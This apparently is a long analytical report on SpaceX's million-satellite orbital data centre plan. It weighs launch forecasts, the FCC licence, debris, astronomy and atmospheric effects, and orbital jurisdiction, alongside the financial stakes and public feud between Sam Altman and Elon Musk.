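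SpaceX would then have launched 96 loads of AI satellites by the end of 2030, for a total of 0.5 to 0.7 GW, or about 0.3% of 189 GW. At the end of 2029 it would have about half as much. If every flight from 2028 on carried AI1s, the 2030 total would be 1.6 to 2.1 GW, or roughly 1%.

On these assumptions, Altman would be right by the main measure, though not by every one. Some people would reasonably say that half a gigawatt mattered, because it would exceed 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic have planned or signed for and would be hundreds of thousands of times the power of Google's test satellite.

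Nishball and colleagues are a little more open to an early start and think the first large orbital data centers could appear "as soon as the turn of the decade". But that date comes from their optimistic base case, and even there the 30% premium for orbit gives most customers a reason to stay on Earth. Canales expects "a pilot fleet at most".

Musk expects far more than this. In the February interview, quoted by Nishball and colleagues, he predicted "a few hundred gigawatts per year of AI in space" within five years. At his own figures of 10 kg per kilowatt and 100 tons per flight, even 200 GW a year would take 20,000 flights a year. In September he wrote that Starship was "2 to 3 years away from hourly flights", or 8,760 a year. To reach that rate from the present pace in three years, the number of flights would have to double about every three and a half months.

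| Forecast | What it would take | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's finance chief: first Starmind satellites in 2027 | A working AI1 in orbit | End of 2027 |
| xAI's head of compute: 1% of global compute in orbit by 2028 | About 0.9 GW, measured against 2026 capacity | End of 2028 at the latest |
| Forethought, fast case: up to 100 GW by the end of 2030 | Rapid reuse in 2027 and at least 48 ships | Early 2028 |
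| Musk: hourly Starship flights | 8,760 flights a year | September 2028 to September 2029 |
| Altman: no large scale this decade | Less than 1% of capacity in orbit | End of 2029 or 2030 |
| Nishball and colleagues: first large sites around the turn of the decade | A cost gap of about 30% | Early 2030s |
| Musk: a few hundred gigawatts launched each year | At least 20,000 flights a year | February 2031 |
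| Forethought, slow case: about 4 GW launched in 2031 | Rapid reuse by mid-2030 and 1,095 flights | End of 2031 |

The xAI side of the reported bet looks likely to lose. SpaceX told investors that it would begin deploying AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest. To reach 0.9 GW by the end of that year, it would have to launch 7,400 AI1 satellites on 125 to 160 Starship flights. In the middle case, Starship would make 36 flights that year.

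The first satellites will reveal little about whether orbital computing can reach a large scale. Musk told Altman on X in July that SpaceX would start launching them next year, which is plausible, but two AI1 prototypes would provide 0.24 MW, or about 0.0001% of 189 GW. The licence doesn't indicate how much capacity will be in orbit by 2030 either, because it gives SpaceX until November 2033 to launch its first satellite (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

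Starship's flights in 2027 will be more informative. SpaceX needs to catch both stages on one flight, fly a used ship again without rebuilding its heat shield, and then cut the time between a ship's flights to days. It also needs its Florida site in service and the FAA's permission for more than 145 launches a year. If few AI satellites have flown by the end of 2028, reaching 1% by the end of 2030 would take nearly all of the 290 launches currently allowed in 2029 and 2030, and possibly more.

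## What would a million satellites do to orbit, sky and air, and who governs them?

SpaceX is very unlikely to have a million satellites in orbit this decade, but it now has US permission to launch that many. A full Starmind constellation would be about 90 times the size of today's Starlink fleet. It would crowd some of the most useful orbits, interfere with telescopes and send hundreds of old satellites a day into the upper atmosphere. The FCC has only partly dealt with the crowding, and it considers environmental effects outside its authority.

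### What the FCC approved

The FCC's order of 25 November, DA 26-1273, is a radio licence. The satellites would send their data by laser, which the FCC does not license, so the agency's authority depends on their backup radios. SpaceX may use those radios only for backup and emergency tracking, status checks and commands, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

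David (2026), in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, quotes the FCC's finding that approval "will serve the public interest" by advancing American leadership in space and AI. This finding does not establish that the business would be profitable. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) points out that permission to use backup radios reveals little about how much computing SpaceX could sell or at what price.

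The FCC's standard rule gives an operator six years to launch half of its constellation and nine years to finish. SpaceX asked for a waiver of the deadlines. The FCC set some anyway, though they are much looser than usual:

| Deadline | Satellites working in their assigned orbits | Computing power at 120 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kW |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
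| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

The most important condition restricts the altitudes SpaceX can use. SpaceX applied for orbits up to 2,000 km and received six bands between 500 and 1,002 km. GeekRadar reports that the FCC accepted its debris plan only for the two bands below 600 km. Before using the other four, which start at 686 km or higher, SpaceX has to submit a final debris plan and get its licence modified. The FCC used the same 600 km cutoff in January, when it put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for higher orbits, as SatNews (2026) reported.

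That condition could affect most of the constellation. In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gave the FCC a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, all between 686 and 1,002 km. SpaceX will have to move a large share of these satellites lower or satisfy the FCC about the higher bands.

The condition matters much less for Altman's forecast. SpaceX plans to fly AI1 at about 600 km. At the spacing in its March layout, one ring at that height would hold about 10,900 AI1 satellites, or 1.3 GW. Two rings would reach the 1% of world capacity used earlier as a test of "at scale", and ten would meet the 2035 deadline.

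### The objections and the FCC's answers

Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) asked the FCC to reject the application. Amazon, whose subsidiary Kuiper Systems is building a rival to Starlink, called Starmind a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said it would take SpaceX "centuries" to build, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). At the rate SpaceX launched Starlink satellites in 2025, launching a million would take more than 300 years, assuming Starship doesn't change that rate.

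Amazon also warned that a "wall of satellites" would block other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself, since a constellation that nobody builds can't shut out competitors. But the two objections are compatible, because a company can discourage rivals by holding permission for a huge system that it builds slowly or not at all. SpaceX gave a better answer when it said that it claims no exclusive right to any orbit or frequency.

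The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly sided with SpaceX before the agency had ruled. Days after Amazon filed its petition, he wrote that Amazon should focus on its own launch deadline, which it was about to miss by roughly 1,000 satellites. Carr was right about the delay, but the delay doesn't affect whether Amazon's objections were correct.

The FCC dealt most fully with Viasat's concern about radio interference. SpaceX said Viasat had assumed that every satellite would transmit all the time. CircleID reports that SpaceX must coordinate with other operators, accept interference from them, and stop any transmission that causes documented harm until it fixes the problem.

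Astronomers got the least from the FCC's decision. The agency said it had dismissed topics outside its authority, such as environmental concerns, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed". A week later it warned again that the constellation could fundamentally threaten ground-based astronomy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky*.

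### How crowded would orbit become?

SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It calculated this by imagining a tube 1 km wide around each orbital path and comparing the total volume of the tubes with the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers available. The March layout has 1,544 paths, and the arithmetic is correct.

But the percentage is a poor measure of collision risk because SpaceX would not spread its satellites evenly. Half of them, 498,740, would share 44 sun-synchronous paths out of a total of 1,544. SpaceX has little choice but to pack these satellites tightly. Only one orbital plane at each height follows the line between day and night, so an operator can add satellites along that ring or stack more rings above it, but can't spread them across other planes at the same height.

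Satellites in the same ring would be about 4 km apart, each half a second behind the one ahead. The rings would be less than 2 km apart in altitude. The other half of the constellation would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator. Satellites there can spend up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, so they would need large batteries.

Neighboring satellites in a ring travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so they pose little danger to each other as long as they can steer. Objects that cross the ring at around 10 km a second are more dangerous.

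A piece of debris that stayed at the height of the sun-synchronous satellites would hit a solar panel about once a year, by a rough calculation. The March layout puts 244,882 of these satellites between 707 and 744 km. If each had AI1's 600 square meters of solar panel, the panels would total about 147 square kilometers and fill about one part in 11,000 of the ring-shaped area they share, which covers 1.65 million square kilometers. The debris would cross this ring twice per orbit, or about 10,600 times a year.

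Satellites can dodge debris that radar tracks, but radar can't reliably track most pieces smaller than about 10 cm. Many hits would only punch a hole in a panel, but some would break off more fragments that could hit other satellites. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that Starmind could cause "a cascading set of space junk collisions", ABC News reports.

Altitude determines how long the danger lasts. At 500 to 600 km, the thin upper atmosphere usually drags a dead satellite down within several years. At 1,000 km, a compact satellite can stay up for centuries, though AI1 would come down sooner because its large, light panels would catch more air.

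The FCC normally requires operators to bring satellites back into the atmosphere within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX wants the option of moving some of its higher satellites to other Earth orbits or into orbit around the sun instead. GeekRadar reports that the FCC deferred this request.

SpaceX has a strong safety record. In March it had more than 10,000 working satellites in orbit and only one dead one. It shares its satellites' predicted positions about every hour and moves them to avoid collisions at a lower level of risk than other operators do. It would also put AI satellites in low orbits first, so that any with serious faults would soon fall out of orbit.

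With Starlink's proportion of dead satellites, a constellation of a million would include about 100 dead ones, which would be remarkably few. But Starlink's number is low partly because its satellites orbit at low altitude, where dead ones don't stay up for long. Dead satellites stay in orbit longer at 1,000 km, so a failure rate that is safe at 500 km could be dangerous there.

SpaceX's rivals would add to the traffic. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 data center satellites, almost five times as many as Starlink now has. According to David, the FCC is reviewing other orbital data center proposals and intends to decide on them quickly. In October, the FCC also approved 15,000 more SpaceX satellites, which will connect directly to phones and other devices (SatNews, 2026). Starmind is far larger than all of these constellations combined.

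Once SpaceX starts deploying satellites, it has to report twice a year how many are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. These reports should give outsiders a better measure of risk than the 0.005% figure.

### What telescopes would see

Satellites shine at night because they are high enough to catch sunlight after the ground below has gone dark. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. A lower magnitude means a brighter object, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. In a very dark place, most people can see stars as faint as about magnitude 6.

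SpaceX wants to keep its AI satellites fainter than magnitude 7, the limit that the International Astronomical Union and other astronomy bodies recommend. A white sheet 30 cm square would be about that bright from 1,000 km away if it faced both the sun and the viewer. AI1's solar panels have about 6,000 times that area.

The goal is difficult but not absurd. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the panels face the sun, so people on the night side of the Earth see their unlit backs. SpaceX is also testing ways to shade or tilt the panels, the radiators and the satellite's body. But the AAS expects the satellites to be "extremely bright objects", mainly because of their size. Nobody has yet measured the brightness of one in orbit, so the two AI1 prototypes due in 2027 will be the first test.

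The AAS has better support for its claim that the satellites would be visible for longer. Near the equator, a satellite directly overhead at 1,000 km stays in sunlight for about two hours after sunset, compared with an hour and a half at Starlink's usual height.

The satellites would interfere with searches for asteroids near the sun more than with most other astronomy. In the March layout, about 60,000 of the dawn-dusk satellites would be above the horizon at the equator when the sky first became fully dark. All of them would be within about 16 degrees of the horizon, which is lower than most telescopes point, but astronomers have to look that low to find asteroids near the sun.

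The satellites in tilted orbits would be a bigger problem for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights. A satellite spends a disproportionate amount of time near the highest latitudes it reaches, which for these orbits are about 30 degrees north and south. Rubin is at 30 degrees south. Even a magnitude 7 satellite would leave a streak in Rubin's images, because the telescope can detect objects millions of times fainter.

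Each AI1 satellite would give off up to about 150 kW of heat as infrared light, which dark paint and careful pointing would not reduce. At 60°C, a radiator shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, which passes through the atmosphere and which some ground telescopes observe. The radiator would keep glowing in the Earth's shadow as long as the chips were running. SpaceX acknowledges that infrared telescopes can detect this heat and that no widely accepted limit on it exists. The company is working with the US National Science Foundation to develop one.

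The magnitude 7 goal is voluntary. SpaceX contends that the FCC has no authority to regulate brightness, so astronomers depend largely on its cooperation.

### Soot and metal in the upper atmosphere

If each satellite lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would mean replacing 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. At AI1's implied weight, 340,000 to 420,000 tons of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere each year. That is about 200 times as much as would burn up if today's Starlink fleet were replaced every five years, and several times most estimates of the mass of meteoroids that enter the atmosphere annually.

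When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminum turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide. These can drift down into the ozone layer and provide surfaces for the reactions that destroy ozone. Rockets add soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Particles last much longer at these heights than near the ground because no rain washes them out.

SpaceX cites two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of re-entering satellites negligible compared with other human activities. It also cites a 2022 US government report, which found that launches reduced total ozone in the stratosphere by much less than 0.1%. Both findings concern far less traffic than a million satellites would require. Replacing 200,000 satellites a year would take 3,400 to 4,300 full Starship flights, more than ten times the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025.

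SpaceX has a good case on carbon dioxide. Running 120 GW of computers on gas power would emit roughly 400 million tons a year. A Starship flight emits around 3,000 tons from its fuel, so 4,300 flights would emit about 13 million tons. That total leaves out emissions from making the satellites and fuel, and carbon savings would not cancel any damage to the ozone layer.

The size of that damage is uncertain. SpaceX itself refers to gaps in the science of how satellites burn up. It promises to deploy in phases, time some re-entries so that scientists can measure them, and adjust its plans to the results. Moving old satellites to other orbits instead of burning them up would reduce the pollution, but any that stay in orbit around the Earth would add to the crowding.

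The FCC approved the constellation without an environmental review, according to Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026). About eight weeks earlier, the agency had voted to exempt satellite licensing from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires such reviews, as SatNews reported in *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

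SpaceX had argued that the law does not cover satellites because it excludes decisions whose effects are "located entirely outside" US jurisdiction. This argument is weak for re-entry, since metal particles also spread through the air above the US. SpaceX's stronger argument was that a federal appeals court had set a precedent in 2024, when it upheld an earlier FCC decision to license Starlink satellites without a full review. But that case concerned thousands of satellites rather than a million.

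### Whose law applies in orbit?

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can claim an orbit as its territory, but the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A computer on a US-registered satellite is therefore under US jurisdiction even when it passes over China.

The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise those activities. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite, or arranges the launch, must pay for damage on the ground whether or not anyone was at fault. For a collision in orbit, it pays only if it or its company was at fault.

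Jurisdiction doesn't mean that every national law applies in orbit. The US Congress passed a specific statute to extend patent law to American spacecraft. Where Congress has not been explicit, companies can argue that a law doesn't apply in space, as SpaceX did over environmental review. Courts may face the same question about laws on data, labor or AI.

An AI developer could avoid a county's planning rules by moving its data centers into orbit, because those rules apply to buildings. Rules about the company or its customers would still apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever their computers are.

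A developer could try to register its satellites in a country with few rules, as shipowners do. But it would still need a rocket, and the country hosting the launch would share liability for any damage, so that country would have a reason to scrutinize the plan. A company with staff, customers and bank accounts in the US or Europe would gain little from registering elsewhere.

Inspectors can't visit a satellite to check what its chips are doing, so an operator could hide that fairly easily. But inspectors could count the satellites from the ground and estimate each one's power from the size of its solar panels, so a large amount of computing would be harder to hide in orbit than in a warehouse.

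Orbit protects hardware from physical theft, as Forethought notes, but it protects an AI model less. The developer has to send the model up from Earth and probably keeps other copies there, so hackers could attack those copies or the link to the satellite. If they took control of a satellite, nobody could go and unplug it.

### One company with the rockets and the AI

SpaceX owns the world's busiest rockets, the Starlink network that would relay the data, and xAI, which competes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If orbital computing became important, SpaceX could decide how soon its AI rivals reached orbit and what they paid. Putting its own satellites first when rockets are scarce would have much the same effect as refusing to launch theirs.

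SpaceX's record of accommodating other operators offers some reassurance. The company says it has launched more than 1,000 satellites on shared flights and has moved its own satellites out of the way of Amazon's launches. But helping a competitor is easy when there is room to spare, and the best orbits for solar power have limited room. SpaceX says its plan leaves enough room for several systems of the same size. That would require companies to fly huge fleets close together in the same few orbital bands, which nobody has tried.

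Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the licence that SpaceX gains no right to particular orbits. SpaceX called this a truism and objected to being the only company singled out. Both are right about the law, because the treaty bars countries from claiming orbits and SpaceX's licence gives it no exclusive use. In practice, though, a company placing satellites among 100,000 of SpaceX's would have to coordinate almost every move with SpaceX.

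Governments could limit this power through competition law, for instance by requiring SpaceX to sell launches to rivals on fair terms. The US would have to impose such terms on a company it relies on to carry its astronauts. The FCC will have another chance to set its own conditions when SpaceX asks to use orbits above 600 km.

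## What do Altman, Musk and others stand to gain from their positions?

Altman and Musk both gain if investors believe them. OpenAI leads a plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers on Earth, while SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June 2026, partly on the promise of data centers in orbit. But Altman's interests are mixed. A few months before he called Musk's plan ridiculous, he reportedly explored buying into a rocket company for much the same purpose.

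### Altman's talks with a rocket maker

In December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman had approached Stoke Space, a startup near Seattle that is developing a fully reusable rocket called Nova. Under one proposal, OpenAI would have made a series of investments worth billions of dollars that could eventually have given it a controlling stake, according to Fox Business' *Sam Altman eyes rocket company to take on Elon Musk*. The aim was to support data centers in space. GeekWire reported that the talks began in the summer of 2025 and picked up in the fall, but were no longer active when the *Journal* published its story.

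The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and Stoke Space would not comment. But Altman had hinted at the idea in public. In June 2025 he asked, "Should I build a rocket company?" In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that people might one day build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, and decide that it "actually makes no sense to put these on Earth".

The talks don't contradict Altman's February remarks, because he accepted then that orbital data centers would make sense "someday". Stoke Space's rocket, Nova, had never flown, and new rockets take a long time to mature. Starship, for example, first flew in 2023 and did not reach orbit until September 2026. A stake in Stoke Space would have been mainly an investment in what the company might do in the 2030s.

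The talks make "ridiculous" look like a judgment on Musk's timetable more than on the idea, since Altman probably wouldn't have considered spending billions on a concept he thought foolish. He may also have had less reason to promote orbital computing once he had no rocket company to go with it, but that is a guess, since the reason the talks ended isn't public. GeekWire suggests that competition from Google may have contributed to their end, because Altman had just ordered OpenAI to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

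### OpenAI's stake in building on Earth

OpenAI leads Stargate, a project announced in January 2025 to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years. If computing in orbit became cheap during that time, those data centers would lose some of their value. OpenAI might also have to buy launches or computing from SpaceX, which owns a direct competitor.

Altman has investors of his own to persuade. OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, the month SpaceX went public (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*). If many people believed that AI computing was about to move to orbit, OpenAI would find it harder to defend its spending on data centers on the ground.

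OpenAI has a reason to play down Musk's plan in public. But it buys so much computing that it would benefit from any cheaper source, so it also has a reason to work out privately whether he is right.

### SpaceX's share sale

SpaceX sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each in its initial public offering, raising $75 billion and valuing the company at $1.77 trillion (Geo News, 2026). Trading began on 12 June. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $85.7 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026). No company had ever raised as much in an initial public offering.

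Musk holds about 6.4 billion SpaceX shares, or 49% of the company, worth some $860 billion at the offering price. He can't sell any of them until about 13 June 2027, according to *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026), an analysis for the research firm PitchBook. SpaceX plans to fly its two AI1 prototypes earlier that year. A successful flight could lift the share price just before he can sell, though nothing suggests that he intends to sell.

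SpaceX will also need much more money. Morgan Stanley analysts expect it to raise an average of $84 billion a year from outside sources between 2027 and 2034, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). That is roughly like repeating the record share sale every year, so SpaceX has to keep investors interested in its AI plans long after the first sale.

Analysts disagree about how much of the offering price rested on orbital computing. The investment research firm Morningstar valued the shares at only $63. In *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reached that figure by weighting three scenarios for the AI business:

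| Scenario | Probability | Computing in orbit by 2035 | Value of the AI business | Value per SpaceX share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital data centers fail or offer no advantage | 43% | None assumed | –$82 billion | $41 |
| They work, with limits | 50% | 2.4 GW | $284 billion | $70 |
| They beat data centers on the ground | 7% | 11.6 GW | $1,370 billion | $154 |

On these estimates, a share is worth $41 if orbital data centers fail. The other $94 of the $135 offering price, or 70%, would depend on orbital computing or on even more distant projects such as a city on Mars. To justify $135 without the more distant projects, an investor would have to put the chance of the best scenario at 77% and rule out the worst.

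Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* attributes the $72 gap between $135 and $63 to SpaceX's whole list of future projects, and the $63 already includes something for computing in orbit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described this analysis inaccurately in *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk’s extraterrestrial data center idea*, reporting the $72 as a premium investors were paying for orbital data centers.

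Granda gives orbital data centers a much smaller role in SpaceX's offering price. Although Morningstar owns PitchBook, Granda values SpaceX's rockets and Starlink at about $1.5 trillion, almost three times Morningstar's figure. That leaves less than $300 billion of the price for AI, which Granda ties mainly to contracts for renting out data centers on the ground. Based on these two analyses, the share of the price that depended on orbital data centers could have been anywhere from very little to more than two-thirds.

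Many of the more bullish forecasts came from banks with an interest in the outcome. *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (Tully, 2026) reports that the banks that ran SpaceX's share sale shared $500 million in fees. In July, when the shares stood at about $160, 17 of these banks published price targets ranging from $190 to $800. Within days the price had dropped to $123. Tully describes this as a fall of nearly 60% from the peak of $211, but it is 42%.

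The Swiss bank UBS expects SpaceX to earn $200 billion a year by 2031 from 200 GW of computing in orbit, as Richardson reported in *Sam Altman suggests SpaceX, Musk investment scammers*. UBS disclosed that SpaceX had paid it fees in the previous 12 months. A bigger problem is that the forecast implies revenue of only $1 billion a year per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt on the ground costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Unless computing in orbit were far cheaper, SpaceX would lose money on it.

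The research firm MoffettNathanson was more skeptical. It rated the shares "neutral" and wrote that "sufficient material inputs will not exist" for Musk to launch 100 GW a year by 2029, according to The Daily Upside.

### The July exchange

The argument between Altman and Musk turned personal a month after the share sale. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had stolen trade secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation. Musk responded on X with "Scam Altman strikes again" and then wrote that Altman "takes scamming to a whole new level".

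Altman replied on Saturday that Musk was the one selling "public market investors on short-term space datacenters", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk Argue Over Who’s Running the Bigger Scam* (2026). Musk answered, "We start flying them next year," and added that Altman could come and see them "if your parole officer approves". He also accused Altman of stealing "an open source AI charity", meaning OpenAI, which both men helped found as a nonprofit in 2015. A jury had rejected Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI in May because he filed it too late, and he has said he will appeal.

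In February Altman criticized Musk's plan, and in July he criticized how Musk was raising money for it. He answered an accusation of scamming with "you're the one", which implied that Musk was misleading investors. High launch costs alone don't prove that. Altman would also need to show that SpaceX led investors to expect orbital data centers soon, and that Musk knew or should have known they wouldn't arrive on time. He offered no evidence for either.

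SpaceX said in its share-sale documents that the first deployments would come no earlier than 2028 and warned that the business might never be viable, which makes Altman's charge harder to support. Musk was far less cautious in interviews and on X, so the charge fits those statements better than it fits the documents.

The word "short-term" in Altman's July post limits his objection and keeps it consistent with "someday". Even in Morningstar's most optimistic scenario, SpaceX's AI revenue is about $32 billion in 2030 and $253 billion in 2035. Altman could be right that orbital computing won't matter this decade, and SpaceX's shareholders could still profit from it in the next.

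Musk's reply did not answer the objection. Putting two prototypes in orbit next year would fulfill his promise to "start flying them" but would not show that a large fleet could make money.

SpaceX's record partly supports both men. Granda tracked 41 of the company's past commitments that had a clear outcome. SpaceX eventually met 66% of them but only 17% on time, and the late ones took an average of 2.2 extra years. With that delay, deployments planned for 2028 would begin in 2030. Investors have good reason to doubt Musk's dates, but the record also suggests that SpaceX usually builds what it describes, especially rockets and spacecraft.

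### Rivals who still do business

By November, Altman and Musk disagreed about how many chips OpenAI would need. Altman had said chipmakers were projecting more chips for OpenAI than it expected to use. On 18 November, Musk said SpaceX's outlook assumed no future sales of computing to OpenAI, and suggested that problems with OpenAI's products might slow its need for computing, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026).

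Each man's comment suits his own business. Altman buys computing power for OpenAI, and buyers benefit when suppliers expect less demand. Musk competes with OpenAI and benefits if investors doubt its growth. But weaker demand from OpenAI, one of the world's largest users of AI computing, would also hurt the case for orbital data centers, which depends on AI companies needing more computing power than data centers on Earth can supply.

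The two companies have also argued over software. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, citing a lack of trust over alleged contract violations by Musk's companies, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*.

OpenAI set a cutoff date of 12 November, then extended it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement, which keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use them. OpenAI did not mention data centers in orbit in the announcement. But the agreement shows that Altman and Musk can insult each other and still let their companies trade, so a feud alone would probably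 not stop OpenAI from renting satellites at an acceptable price.

### Where other executives stand

Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, holds a view close to Altman's. In June he told shareholders of SoftBank's telecoms business that the next few years of AI would matter far more than "what might happen a decade or so from now". He mainly argued that free solar power saves little, because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost compared with chips. He added that the cost of launch and maintenance would cancel out the saving.

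SoftBank is an investor in OpenAI and one of Stargate's main backers, with an initial commitment of $19 billion, so Son stands to lose a lot if AI data centers move to orbit. He is still right that electricity is a small part of a large data center's yearly cost, about 7% by Epoch AI's figures. But that doesn't refute Musk's claim that companies won't be able to get enough power on Earth at any reasonable price.

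Musk had attacked Son's plans much as Altman later attacked Musk's. When Stargate was announced, Musk wrote that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" and could not pay for it.

Jeff Bezos has business interests in data centers both on the ground and in orbit. He founded Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud computing businesses and asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application. He also owns Blue Origin, which wants to launch data center satellites. Bezos has expressed interest in computing in orbit, and a delay to SpaceX would give Blue Origin time to catch up, so Amazon's objections to Starmind are weak evidence of whether he thinks the idea can work.

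Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, supports the idea on a longer timescale. Google has a test satellite in orbit through Project Suncatcher, but thinks launch may not become cheap enough until the mid-2030s. That is closer to Altman's "someday" than to Musk's two or three years. Google can wait because it has large data centers on the ground and designs its own AI chips, and a modest research program lets it pursue the idea later.

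### Has an AI developer bought computing in orbit?

The closest thing to an order for orbital computing has come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 6 May 2026, it agreed to rent Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 GPUs. As part of the deal, Anthropic "expressed interest" in helping to develop several gigawatts of computing in orbit, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026).

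An expression of interest does not commit Anthropic to anything. Anthropic gave up little by including it in a deal for computing it needed immediately, and SpaceX gained a prominent potential customer two weeks before publishing its share-sale filing. In its announcement, SpaceX made the orbital plans conditional on solving the engineering problems.

Anthropic's agreements to buy computing capacity from SpaceX, signed and amended between May and October, could cost it up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Anthropic expects to have all of the capacity by the end of December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it. SpaceX won't have launched an AI1 by then, so the computers must be on the ground.

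Google's contract is also for computing on Earth. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for access to Nvidia chips until June 2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars, equal to about US$30 billion.) In November, Musk said that Google wanted to rent more, according to Popa's *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (2026).

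None of these agreements commits an AI developer to buying computing in orbit. Starcloud has partnered with the data center company Crusoe to offer limited GPU time in space from early 2027, but Crusoe would resell the computing rather than use it to develop its own models. The most certain customer for SpaceX's orbital computing is its own AI business.

Together, Anthropic and Google will soon pay SpaceX about $48 billion a year, more than two and a half times its total revenue in 2025. Musk therefore profits from the shortage of computing on Earth whether or not he can supply it from orbit. The shortage of power on Earth that he warns about is also why customers pay so much for Colossus.

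### Does it matter who benefits?

These interests are a reason to check what each man says, but they don't prove him wrong. Altman's comparison of launch and electricity costs uses prices that others can look up, and the result doesn't depend on who owns shares in OpenAI. Musk could also be right about the shortage of power, even though being right would make him richer.

Motive matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. SpaceX knows what AI1 weighs and what a Starship flight costs, and it gains if investors believe both numbers are low, so its figures deserve caution until the satellites fly. Altman's "very rough math" also deserves caution, because he stated his conclusion confidently without giving any numbers.

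Statements that go against a speaker's interest are better evidence than those that serve it. Altman did not need to concede that a rival's plan would make sense one day. SpaceX went beyond the usual legal warnings when it told investors that the plan depends on a fully reusable Starship. SpaceX and Altman, the plan's best-known critic, largely agree that it would not be profitable at today's launch costs.
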